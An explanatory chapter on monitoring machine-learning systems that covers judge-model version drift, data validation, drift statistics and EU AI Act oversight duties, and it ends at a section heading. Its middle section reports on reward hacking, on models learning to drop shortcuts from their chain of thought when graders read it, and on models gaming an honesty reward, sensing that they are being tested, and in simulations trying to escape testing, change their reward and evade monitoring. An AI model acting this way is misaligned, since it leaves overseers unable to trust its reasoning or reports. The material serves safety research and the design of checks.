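### When the model is the judge

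Many companies produce more text than people can check, so they ask a second language model, which researchers call a judge, to grade the output of the first. The judge's supplier can change it too, so the grading may change even when the work being graded has not. Abou Mrad and colleagues point out that an update to the underlying model creates a new judge even if the product keeps its name.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) distinguishes three ways an update can change a judge. Suppose a judge gives proposal A 4 for soundness and 2 for novelty, and proposal B 2 for soundness and 4 for novelty. If soundness counts for 60% and novelty for 40%, A scores 3.2 and B 2.8.

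A new version might take 0.5 off every score, leaving A at 2.7 and B at 2.3. The order is the same, so the company can correct the scores or lower its pass mark. The new version might instead weight novelty at 60%, which gives A 2.8 and B 3.2. Adjusting the totals can't restore the original order, so the company has to grade everything again or keep the old judge. If the new version gives every proposal a 3, the company should not use it.

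Zhang and Yang tested updates to three families of open-weight models on a frozen set of research proposals:

| Update | What happened to the scores |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | More lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations, on weak and strong proposals alike |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | Stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | The same score for 93% of the proposals |

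The new Mistral judge still wrote a different, relevant explanation for each proposal, so a person who read a few of its reports would have seen nothing wrong. Only the spread of the scores revealed the change. After the update, 59% of the proposals in the top 30% were replaced, but the researchers estimate that the update caused only about 14 of those 59 percentage points. The old version was already erratic, and two runs of the same version would produce the rest. The new Gemma judge was better than the old one at telling sound proposals from flawed ones, but its scores were still not comparable with earlier ones.

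Three updates can't show which direction is typical, but other studies also find no consistent direction. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, one update of Claude Sonnet moved its severity by 45 points and the next moved it 133 points the other way. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found no reliable gain in accuracy between neighbouring releases of the MiniMax models.

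Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 requests before a company switches to a new version of a model that grades items. The company grades a stored set of examples of known quality with the old and new versions. It then checks whether the scores have bunched together, whether the order has changed by more than it does between two runs of one version, and whether items have crossed the pass mark. When they applied the check to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the newer model was stricter by 0.45 standard deviations, and 12.5% of the 48 examples crossed the pass mark. On a larger set, the shift was 0.73 standard deviations and 33% crossed, so the small check identified the kind of problem correctly but underestimated its size. Correcting the scores reduced the 33% to 19%. The researchers set their thresholds after seeing part of their data, and nobody has yet tested the check on an update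 in a working company.

The stored examples also help to show which model changed, the question in the title of *Who Drifted* (2026). If the lender updates its payslip reader and its judge in the same week and the grades fall, either could be the cause. The lender can tell them apart by having the judge grade old, stored answers again. Those answers have not changed, so any change in their grades must come from the judge.

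The judge's instructions need the same care as its version. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an audit of three commercial programs that write doctors' notes, in which a judge reviewed a list of suspected errors. Changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

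## Training runs in which the grader read the wrong text

A faulty grader gives a finished model the wrong scores, but during training its scores also change the model. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have each reported training runs in which an automatic grader read the model's private reasoning, which developers often prefer to leave ungraded.

### How a grader shapes a model

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each attempt is called an episode. An environment consists of a task, the tools the model may use on it, and its grader. The model writes out its reasoning, also called the chain of thought, before giving an answer. The grader may be a set of tests, another language model, or both.

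A model can score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model asked to repair a program until it passes its tests may rig the tests instead. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues showed in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) that a second model catches such shortcuts far more often if it reads the first model's reasoning as well as its actions. In one training run at OpenAI, staff noticed two shortcuts that worked in nearly all the environments. Baker and colleagues also found that if the reasoning affects the score, a model can learn, with enough training, to keep taking shortcuts and stop writing about them.

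In a hypothetical training run, a successful attempt scores 1 and a failed one 0, but the grader takes the point away whenever it recognises a shortcut. Honest attempts succeed 40% of the time, so they average 0.4. The grader recognises 30% of shortcuts from the answer alone, so shortcuts average 0.7 whether or not the reasoning mentions them. Training will make shortcuts more common, but it won't discourage the model from writing about them, so someone who reads the reasoning can find the faulty environment and repair it.

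Suppose a programmer changes the step that prepares the grader's input, and the grader starts to receive the model's reasoning too. It recognises 90% of the shortcuts that the model mentions, so these score 0.1 on average. Unmentioned shortcuts still average 0.7, and training now favours them over everything else. No error appears, because the grader accepts any text.

### Google's penalty on the reasoning

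*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The figures for the run come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng quotes on the forum LessWrong in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026). The run was small, and no model in use came from it.

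Over the run, words related to hacking became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while answer features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If the 26% reflects the number of shortcuts, every 100 at the start became 126 at the end. The number the model did not mention rose from 11 to 46, and the number it mentioned fell from 89 to 80. Searching the reasoning for suspicious words would have shown a large improvement, and counting the mentioned shortcuts would have shown a small one, even though the model was taking more shortcuts than before.

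A reviewer who relied on the reasoning could have caught at most 89% of the shortcuts at the start and 64% at the end. She would have had no sign of the decline, because the reasoning did not mention the shortcuts she missed. The wrong number in the loan officer's file did not depend on what she looked for, whereas this fault trained the model to produce reasoning that looked clean. Google's analysts could see the change because they also examined the answers.

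In a comparable run after Google stopped showing the grader the model's reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. With only two runs, the difference could be due to chance, but it supports the view that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking. A model can also drop a subject from its reasoning without intending to hide it, and the reviewer would have the same problem.

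### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on 7 April with the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, disclosed that a technical error had exposed the model's reasoning to the reward calculation in about 8% of training episodes. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which customers were already using. Opus 4.6 had come out in February, so the error was at least two months old.

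Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, reviewed the case in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT is chain of thought). It counts this as at least the second independent such accident at Anthropic, after a smaller one in Opus 4.6. It also mentions an older case in which the company seems to have had no clear policy.

| Model | Share of training episodes affected | Cause |
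|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Opus 4 | Not stated in the review | Unclear priorities about grading the reasoning |
| Anthropic's Opus 4.6 | Under 0.01%, mostly near the end of training | A technical error |
| Anthropic's Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview | About 8% | A separate technical error |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | A grader with access to the reasoning |

A reader's comment on the review quotes Anthropic saying that the larger error affected only office tasks, tasks that involve operating a computer's graphical interface, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. Redwood Research does not say how Anthropic found the error. It guesses that the error occurred because many groups built environments in parallel, any of them could make the mistake, and nobody was responsible for checking them all. If so, the case resembles the query at Cloudflare that relied on a condition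 nobody had written down.

Redwood Research praised Anthropic's openness and noted that the company did not rely much on readable reasoning to argue that the models were safe. It was concerned that a similar mistake could matter much more with later models. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* quotes Anthropic's admission that its errors in training, monitoring and evaluation showed a standard of rigour "insufficient for more capable future models".

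The same review commended OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training. Redwood Research based this conclusion largely on the models' behaviour, since they often wrote openly about their intent to misbehave. Soon after the review, OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen the reasoning in part of the training of several recent models. Outsiders evidently cannot tell from a model's reasoning whether a grader has read it.

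### What the models learned from it

OpenAI investigated whether the fault had done any damage and showed Redwood Research a draft of its findings. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes the evidence. Graders that saw the reasoning gave scores close to those of graders that did not. A measure of how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the reasoning also stayed about the same through the affected stages. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on this measure, but did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

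Redwood Research mostly agreed that substantial harm was unlikely. It said the disclosure had made it more worried, and that the evidence removed about 80% of that added worry. Its remaining doubt is about effects too small for these tests to detect.

The graders that saw the reasoning agreed with those that did not about as often as two versions of the blind grader agreed with each other when their instructions differed slightly. If two blind versions disagree on 3% of attempts, a further 1% caused by the reasoning would be hard to see. And 1% could matter in a very long training run. Redwood Research guesses that the run might have processed ten trillion tokens, which gives

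10,000,000,000,000 × 1.5% × 1% = 1.5 billion tokens

on which the reasoning changed the score. It is plausible, in Redwood Research's view, that this exceeds the training in almost any published study of how quickly reasoning stops being informative.

In the worst case the review describes, the grader penalizes only a rare kind of statement. Suppose the model's reasoning mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader marked down only those. That is 15 episodes in every million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error.) The model might stop mentioning such goals while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same, so the general measure would not change. Redwood Research estimates a chance of perhaps 3% that the training suppressed concerning statements of this kind. OpenAI's staff told the reviewers that they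 thought the scenario unlikely but could not share the reason.

OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately graded reasoning, and all but one had more affected samples than any released model. The properties it tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, did not change much. Redwood Research finds this persuasive for those properties but suspects that rare admissions may respond at a different speed. It adds that the public evidence would not convince a reader who assumed that OpenAI had reported results selectively.

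Less is known about Anthropic's models. According to Transformer, tools that examine a model's internal activity suggested that Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested, without writing so in its reasoning, in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing. The 8% may be partly responsible, but there are other possible causes. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks Anthropic's models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's mainly because they sometimes do their thinking in the answer. The grader is supposed to read the answer, so he thinks pressure on it may carry over to the reasoning.

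*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that a badly specified reward can also make reasoning less informative, so keeping the reasoning out of the grader's input may not be enough to keep it informative. The effects may persist after the fault is fixed, because developers train new models partly on text from older ones.

A developer may also lack a suitable test when it releases a model. Cheng reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was better than any current model at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, which makes the reasoning weaker evidence. Nobody knew this when the model came out, because the benchmark that measures it did not exist yet. There is no evidence that accidental grading caused this ability.

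### Checking what the grader receives

The mistake is easy to recognise for anyone who reads the grader's input and knows that reasoning does not belong there. Redwood Research suggests that someone read 100 randomly chosen inputs. With 8% of episodes affected, about eight of them would contain reasoning, and the chance that none would is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. If only 0.01% were affected, the sample would have a 1% chance of including an affected episode, and a 95% chance would take about 30,000 inputs. A sample drawn before training starts may also miss some of the environments. Redwood Research recommends extra attention to the last stages of training, where a few episodes may have an outsized effect.

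A program can do a similar check on far more episodes. It takes a stored attempt, replaces only the reasoning, and has the grader score both versions. In the hypothetical example, removing the mention of a shortcut would raise the average score from 0.1 to 0.7. Scores from language model graders vary from one run to the next, so the program has to compare the difference between the two versions' scores with that variation. This check, like OpenAI's comparison of graders, would miss a very weak effect.

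Redwood Research estimated that noticing Anthropic's larger error should have taken someone a few hours, and that building a fairly reliable check for new environments would take one person a couple of weeks. These are an outsider's guesses, and the review presents its account of events inside Anthropic as speculation.

OpenAI found its fault by building a program that detects graded reasoning and running it over past training. Redwood Research hopes the program will also stop the fault from recurring. Google, as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it in *Gemini 4 Argon*, avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal, but it uses what they find to repair and harden environments. Repairing an environment removes the shortcut for every later attempt, whereas penalizing one suspicious transcript changes what the model writes.

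Anthropic has had to check more than what its graders read. Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026) reports that in February, while training Mythos Preview, the company noticed the model writing comments to a "reviewer" in tasks that had none. The model had also learned that adding many warnings and caveats raised its score on a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to a copy of the model saved three days earlier and changed the environment before continuing.

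By spring, Anthropic was creating environments faster than its tools could check them, and alerts that needed human attention were piling up. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt much of the review process. More than 10% of the environments had some problem, and Anthropic corrected and certified them before using them again. That figure counts environments with any kind of fault, so it can't be compared with the 8% of episodes.

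To study the effects of such faults, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that had allowed reward hacking. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test system, attack other computers, change its own reward and evade monitoring. Anthropic's production models did not do this in the same tests, which suggests that the ordinary level of faults did not have this effect, at least in the situations tested.

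The review in April also turned up alerts that had been right. Human reviewers had seen them and dismissed them as false alarms.

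## Automatic checks on incoming data

People who dismiss a true alert have often just seen many false ones. Software that checks a model's inputs can easily produce many false alerts, because it may test thousands of inputs every day and most changes in data are harmless. Some checks compare each value with a written rule, and others compare today's data as a whole with earlier data. A system that Google described in 2019 does both.

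### Written rules for each input

Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019), in *Data Validation for Machine Learning*, argue that the data a model reads deserve the same care as its code. (Other researchers cite the paper under the name of Eric Breck, its first author.) Their system relies on a schema, which lists the inputs a model expects and the type, permitted values and presence of each. For the lender in the payroll example, part of a schema might look like this:

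| Input | Type | Must be present in | Permitted values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income, in thousands | Number | 100% of applications | 0 to 100 |
| Employment status | Text | 99% | Employed, self-employed, retired, unemployed |
| Earlier default | Yes/no | 100% | 0 or 1 |

The software would raise an alarm for an income of −3, or on a day when one application in ten arrived without an employment status. TensorFlow, Google's open-source toolkit for machine learning, has a reference list of such checks. One of them reports an anomaly if a yes/no input stored as a whole number has any value above 1.

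A schema can also record facts that the data type doesn't reveal. A column of whole numbers may hold codes for categories, in which case its average means nothing. Google's schema also records an input's lifecycle stage, because a fault in an experimental input matters less than a fault in one that customers' decisions depend on. The entries resemble those of a data contract, but the model's owner can write a schema without the supplier's agreement, which a contract requires.

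The software drafts the schema from the training data, and the team corrects the draft. If the training data already contain a fault, the draft will treat it as normal.

Suppose an application arrives with the employment status "contractor" and fails the check. Somebody has to decide whether the data or the schema is wrong. Google's software proposes an edit to the schema, and the team that owns the pipeline either approves it or has the data repaired. The team stores the schema with its code and reviews changes to both in the same way, so it has a dated record of what it expected of each input. Cloudflare's engineers had no such record for their feature query. Approving an edit is also a form of human oversight and, like other forms, can become a habit. If an engineer accepts every proposed edit, the check will stop catching the faulty values.

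### Yesterday's data and the training data

Net pay passes every rule in the table, so Google's system also compares whole distributions. It compares each day's data with the previous day's to find sudden changes, and with the training data to find differences that engineers call training-serving skew. Skew often arises because different programs prepare the training data and the live data.

The two comparisons miss different faults. If the share of applicants with an earlier default fell by a quarter of a percentage point a day, it would drop from 30% to 5% in 100 days without changing noticeably on any one day. Only the comparison with training data would catch this, or a fault that has been there since launch, as the zeros in Allegheny may have been. But after a harmless and lasting change, such as a new branch in a university town, that comparison would raise an alarm every day until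 somebody retrained the model or chose a new baseline.

Google made the system part of TFX, its platform for machine-learning pipelines, and hundreds of its product teams used it on several petabytes of data a day. Zinkevich's team reported that the system detected errors earlier, led to better models and saved engineers time in tracing faults. This is the developers' account, without a comparison group. Google later released the software as open source, and *TensorFlow Data Validation* (Caveness, Zinkevich and colleagues, 2020) describes that version.

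### The population stability index

To compare two distributions, the software needs a number for the distance between them. Lenders often use the population stability index (PSI). An analyst divides an input's values into bins and compares the share of cases in each bin at two times:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

The two factors always have the same sign, so every term is zero or positive, and a rise in one bin can't cancel a fall in another.

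Suppose 30% of the lender's applicants have defaulted before. Then a query starts returning zeros for some of them, and the recorded share falls to 5%.

| Earlier default | Old share | New share | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.25 × ln(0.05/0.30) = 0.448 |
| No | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.25 × ln(0.95/0.70) = 0.076 |

The sum is 0.52. By convention, an index below 0.10 counts as stable and one above 0.25 calls for action, so this fault would set off the alarm.

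In a milder case, the lender sorts incomes into low, middle and high, and the shares move from 50%, 30% and 20% to 40%, 30% and 30%. The terms are 0.022, 0 and 0.041, and the index is 0.06. This triggers no alarm, although the share of high earners has grown by half.

### Why the alarm lines are only conventions

No theory connects an index of 0.25 with a loss of accuracy, and the same reading can mean quite different things. If an input has a bell-shaped distribution that shifts without changing shape, the index with many narrow bins is close to the square of the shift in standard deviations, so a reading of 0.25 corresponds to a shift of half a standard deviation. The payroll switch lowers every recorded income by about 27%. If the logarithms of income follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, the switch shifts them by 0.62 standard deviations and produces an index of about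 0.38, which is enough for an alarm.

The threshold is far too lax for rare events. When a recall rate triples from 5% to 15%, the index is only 0.12, even though a clinic could detect the change within about 50 cases.

The number of cases matters too. When nothing has changed, chance alone produces an average index of about

(B − 1) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where B is the number of bins and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of cases in the two periods. With ten bins and 100 applications in each period, that is 0.18, so a small lender would often cross the 0.10 line for no reason. With 100,000 applications in each period it is about 0.0002, and the 0.06 in the income example would certainly be a real change.

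However, a real change in the data need not make the model worse. In *Expert Monitoring*, Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2024) give the example of a campaign that brings many young customers to a web shop. The customers' ages shift, but the shop's model for predicting which customers will leave still works for the new ones.

A model can also stay accurate when its input data has an obvious fault. If an input that the model hardly uses goes blank, its predictions stay almost the same. Conversely, accuracy can fall with no visible change in the inputs, as in Solozobov's loan experiment.

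### Five false alarms a day

A team can replace the fixed lines with statistical tests, which have a known error rate. Suppose the lender's model has 500 inputs, the software tests each one daily, and each test has a 1% chance of raising an alarm when nothing has changed. The tests would then raise 500 × 0.01 = 5 false alarms a day, or about 1,800 a year. If a real fault occurs once a month and the tests catch every one, fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is real. The real alarms would be rare targets, which people tend to miss, as in Wolfe's baggage experiment.

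The lender could make each test stricter. If each input had a 0.002% chance of a false alarm, the lender would get a false alarm about every 100 days. But each test would then need about 2.4 times as many cases to detect the same change, so small faults would go undetected for longer.

These figures also assume that the data don't change from day to day, but people shop and browse differently at weekends, and with enough data a test will detect every such difference. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a common choice, measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions (running totals of the shares, from the lowest value to the highest). With a million records a day, a gap of 0.0023 is enough to trigger an alarm at the 1% level. Odd values in 1% of the records can cause a gap of that size without visibly affecting the model.

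### How Meta's engineers came to ignore their alarms

*Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had schema checks like Google's, but they did not reliably catch the failures that mattered. Engineers had to list rules for each input, and they couldn't keep the lists up to date as the data changed and colleagues left.

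Another check messaged the engineer on duty whenever the share of filled-in values in any input fell by more than 30%. It raised so many false alarms that engineers silenced it. Some adjusted the threshold by hand and got better results, but this took months and the best threshold differed between datasets. They eventually abandoned the method.

Meta needed alarms because its models retrain on the latest data every few hours or days, often before anyone has repaired a fault. Shankar and colleagues give the example of an app release in which the sound doesn't work. Inputs such as "the sound is muted" become wrong, and the predictions get worse. The model then retrains on the faulty data and adapts to it, so the predictions get worse again when the sound comes back. The usual test before a retrained model goes live doesn't catch the problem, because the test records contain the same fault.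 Blocking every doubtful update would soon leave the live model out of date.

The team therefore built a method called GATE, which works on one day's data at a time:

1. It calculates six statistics for each input, including the share of filled-in values, the mean and the number of distinct values.
2. It expresses each statistic as a distance from the past week's average, in standard deviations.
3. It groups inputs that tend to move together and averages the distances within each group.
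4. It compares the day's averages with those of the most similar earlier days that had no fault, and raises an alarm if the distance is unusually large.

Comparing a Monday with individual earlier days, including weekends, keeps ordinary weekly patterns from triggering an alarm. Grouping inputs helps because Meta's data scientists create many versions of one fact, such as whether someone watched a video for one, two or five seconds. Testing each input separately raises an alarm for every version when that fact changes.

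Shankar and colleagues tested GATE on two Instagram pipelines, each with a month of data and at least 20,000 inputs. They counted a day as faulty if the model's error rose, its predicted probabilities went wrong or users clicked less, in each case by more than a set amount. They set each method to catch 90% of the faulty days and measured its precision, the share of its alarms that were right. GATE's precision was 2.9 times that of an earlier general-purpose method on one pipeline and 1.3 times on the other. The gain was smaller on the second because about half of its days were faulty, so an alarm on a random day would be right about half the time.

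The trial lasted only a month. Under the strictest definition, the first pipeline had only about five faulty days, so one or two more alarms would have changed the result noticeably. Grouping can also hide a fault in a single input, an effect the trial did not measure. Shankar and colleagues note that a programming error usually breaks a single input. In a group of 50 inputs, where normal distances average about 0.8 standard deviations, one input that is 15 standard deviations off raises the group's average only to about 1.1. GATE is better suited to faults that affect a whole group of inputs at once.

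In one case, a model had been performing badly for several days and nobody knew why. It had more than 10,000 inputs, and most of them looked abnormal in at least one statistic. Most of the input names in GATE's most abnormal group were related to audio, which pointed to a bug in the sound. This worked because GATE records which inputs are in each group. *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (2023), the conference version by the same team, gives "Cluster No. 12 drifted" as an example of an alert that an engineer can't use.

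### What teams watch

Few companies have Meta's resources. In the seven focus groups that Leest and colleagues held, teams tracked the following:

| What they track | Groups, of 7 |
|---|---|
| Distribution of the model's predictions | 6 |
| Inputs at the moment of prediction | 5 |
| Decisions based on the predictions | 4 |
| Real-world outcomes | 4 |
| Processed tables that feed the model | 3 |
| Source tables | 2 |

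Most teams therefore look for upstream faults several steps downstream of where they begin. A separate data team often tests the source tables. Only two groups had automatic checks based on facts about the world, such as that a customer's age lies between 0 and 120 or that the share of positive predictions stays near 5%. Others relied on people elsewhere in the company to notice problems, and one practitioner said, "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool." One team had version numbers but had not connected them to its graphs, so an engineer who saw a sudden jump had to look up what had changed that day.

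In *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 91 people in 11 countries. Of these, 77% said they monitored their systems in use, mostly with automated tools, though 19% of all respondents did it by hand and 9% relied on user complaints and other feedback. Finding and fixing a problem took one or two days for 44% of them, and three days or more for about 40%.

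Three-quarters of respondents who monitored had met a problem in live use, compared with only about half of those who did not. Monitoring is unlikely to cause faults, so it probably reveals them, and some people probably start monitoring after a bad experience. The survey could not count failures that nobody noticed. Its participants came from social media and a paid panel, more than a third were in Pakistan, and two-thirds worked in teams of ten or fewer. When asked what they wanted to monitor, one participant added model versions and updates, which were not among the listed options.

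### Why people stop reading the alerts

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that follows too many alerts, most of which need no action. In Naveed and colleagues' survey, participants who described difficulties with monitoring complained most often about the extra work, including false alarms, and then about setting up the tools, especially the thresholds. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) reviewed 44 studies in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* and found, as at Meta, that repeated alerts that need no action lead teams to ignore the monitoring or switch it off.

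Leest and colleagues attribute much of the problem to missing business knowledge. Their review of 94 studies found that engineers typically make up rules when they launch a model, such as an alert if the share of premium accounts changes by more than 10%. The reasons for these rules are often recorded only in chat messages or private notes. When the alert goes off a year later, the engineer on duty may never have worked on that model, and can't tell whether a 12% change is a sales campaign or a broken table.

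Leest's *Expert Monitoring* proposes collecting that knowledge beforehand. A marketing expert might state that a campaign for young people would bring the average customer age to 18, give or take a year. When an input drifts, the software calculates how well each stored scenario explains the new data, compared with the training data, and shows the engineer the most likely causes. So far the team has tested this only on simulated data. It worked best when the experts' estimates were accurate, and it could still work with a poor estimate if the expert had said they were unsure.

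An easier remedy is to combine signals. One focus group acts on a shift only if several signals move together, for example the share of missing values in an input and the distribution of predictions. If the lender counts alarms from its 500 input tests only on days when a test of the predictions also raises an alarm, and that test also has a 1% false alarm rate, false alarms fall from five a day to about five in 100 days. But the rule misses any fault that leaves the predictions looking normal.

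There is little evidence on how well such remedies work in practice. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources, 78 of which presented a method or tool. Of these 78, 45 had no formal evaluation, 24 were tested offline or under controlled conditions, and nine were tested in live use. The tools largely automate problem detection, but people still do much of the work of configuring them, investigating alarms and deciding what to do. Shankar's team measured false alarms at Meta, but this does not show whether engineers were still reading GATE's alerts a year later.

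### What each check misses

A team with limited attention has to choose among checks that fail in different places.

| Check | Finds | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | Missing columns, impossible values, new categories | Wrong values that look normal, such as net pay in place of gross |
| Drift measure | Sudden shifts in an input, such as a wave of zeros | A changed link between inputs and outcome, and faults in few records |
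| Output rate | Faults that move many decisions the same way | Errors that cancel out or affect few decisions |
| Outcome data | Any loss of accuracy, once enough outcomes are in | Everything during the wait, and cases without an outcome |
| Sampled human review | Outputs that contradict the original evidence | Rare faults, and faults in the evidence itself |

Schema checks take few resources and rarely raise false alarms, so they are a sensible first step. They could have caught Cloudflare's duplicated inputs, but not Equifax's plausible-looking scores.

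Drift measures cover some of that gap, but a fault that causes a large change in an input can cause a much smaller change in the model's output. Suppose the lender's model refuses 40% of applicants with a recorded default and 10% of the others. With 30% recorded defaults, it refuses 0.30 × 40% + 0.70 × 10% = 19% of applicants. After the query starts returning zeros, the recorded share is 5% and the refusal rate is 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 10% = 11.5%. The lender now approves an additional 7.5% of all applicants, whom the model would have refused with correct data. The index is 0.52 for the input but only 0.04 for the refusals, so a team that acts only when both exceed 0.25 would not respond to the fault.

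A test designed for rates would do much better than the index here, because it needs about 150 applications to detect a fall from 19% to 11.5%. The team would still have to work out whether a query had failed or better applicants had started to apply. They can do that more quickly by looking at the input's own history, so it helps to record every input's statistics each day, even if only the output rate can raise an alarm. An engineer can then look back through them without having received 500 alerts. Meta's engineer found the audio bug in roughly this way.

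Outcome data would eventually expose the missing defaults, because the extra loans would go bad, unlike the wrong refusals after the payroll switch.

Sampled review is the only check in the table that doesn't depend on the recorded inputs, provided the reviewer works from the original document. It finds rare faults slowly. A reviewer who checks 50 random cases a week has a 99% chance each week of seeing at least one affected case if the fault affects 10% of cases, but only a 39% chance if it affects 1%. A reviewer who sees one wrong income among 50 may also correct it and move on, as Allegheny's screeners did with wrong scores.

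A team can measure what its checks miss by planting faults in the data. The lender could take a copy of last month's data, change a tenth of the recorded defaults to zeros, replace gross pay with net pay for one employer, and see which checks raise an alarm and how many days they take. Running the same checks on an unaltered copy would show how many false alarms they raise. The team needs both results because an engineer could catch every planted fault by lowering the thresholds, but this could raise so many false alarms that staff would soon stop reading them.

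## Laws that require human oversight and monitoring

Companies have mostly chosen for themselves how many of these checks to run. From December 2027, European Union law will require human oversight and monitoring of AI systems in sensitive areas such as credit and hiring. US medical and banking regulators have each taken a narrower approach.

### Four articles of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts most of its duties on providers, which develop an AI system and sell it or put it into use under their own name, and deployers, which use the system in their work. A company that sells a breast-screening program is a provider, and the hospital that runs it is a deployer. A bank that builds and uses its own credit model is both. The most relevant parts of the Act here are *Article 14*, *Article 12*, *Article 26* and *Article 72*.

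Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The system must enable the people assigned to this work to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse any output
- stop the system safely.

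The article thus makes the same people responsible for rejecting single outputs and for noticing that the system has changed. Someone looking at one image at a time could hardly have noticed the scanner upgrade in Scotland.

The AI Act's rule on automation bias requires only awareness. Doctors with 20 hours of AI training still followed planted errors, so awareness may not achieve much. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe responsibility for the problem as asymmetric. The provider must make awareness possible, but the deployer decides who reviews cases and how long they get for each. Article 26 requires deployers to choose people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither this rule nor the one on automation bias sets a maximum workload or a minimum catch rate.

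Article 12 requires systems to record events automatically. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and deployer. The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. According to the AAI Institute's *Record-keeping*, it does not specify which data any other system must record. A hospital's log could therefore satisfy the article without including the scanner's software version, the detail that explained the jumps at Grampian.

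Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Banks keep their logs under financial rules instead. Six months of logs would not have covered the fault in Allegheny, which lasted more than two years.

After the sale, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan. The data "may be provided by deployers" or come from other sources. The Commission must publish guidance on these plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027.

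The EU postponed these duties before they took effect. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for credit assessment, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. It also mentions a grace period for older systems. In general, the Act covers a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A screening program that a private hospital buys in 2027 could therefore stay outside the Act however many times the hospital upgrades its scanners.

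### Who must act after an upstream change

Suppose the duties already apply to an EU hospital whose scanner gets new software and to an EU lender whose payroll company switches from gross to net pay.

| | Scanner upgrade | Redefined income field |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | The hospital must monitor the AI as instructed, and check that the images suit it if it controls them | The lender must check that the income data suit the model if it controls them |
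| Provider | The AI company must analyse performance data | The model's developer, possibly the lender itself, must do the same |
| Whoever made the change | The scanner manufacturer has no duty under these four articles | The payroll company has no duty under these four articles |

Article 26 makes deployers responsible for input data only "to the extent" that they control it. The hospital owns the scanner and agrees to the upgrade, but the manufacturer writes the software. The lender chooses the payroll company and runs the nightly job, but it does not decide what the income field contains. A court could rule either way on whether the hospital or the lender controls its input data.

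Where the deployer controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are "relevant and sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose. Net pay is clearly relevant to a loan, and the payroll file may represent the lender's applicants well. But this wording does not require the deployer to check whether a field still means what it meant when the model was fitted.

Under the EU AI Act, deployers must monitor a system "on the basis of" the provider's instructions, so the duty depends heavily on what those instructions include. A hospital must report every scanner update and compare the AI's weekly recall rate with its readers' if the instructions require it. If they mention neither, the hospital might never count recalls. It must suspend the system if it has reason to think that the AI may present a risk, but it is less likely to have such a reason if it doesn't count recalls. A bank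 counts as having met the monitoring duty if it follows the governance rules in EU financial law, so whether it must make such checks depends on those rules.

The upgrade at Grampian may not count as a substantial modification either, because nobody had changed the AI. The Act uses that term for a change to the AI system that the provider did not plan in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose.

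### Green's argument against relying on reviewers

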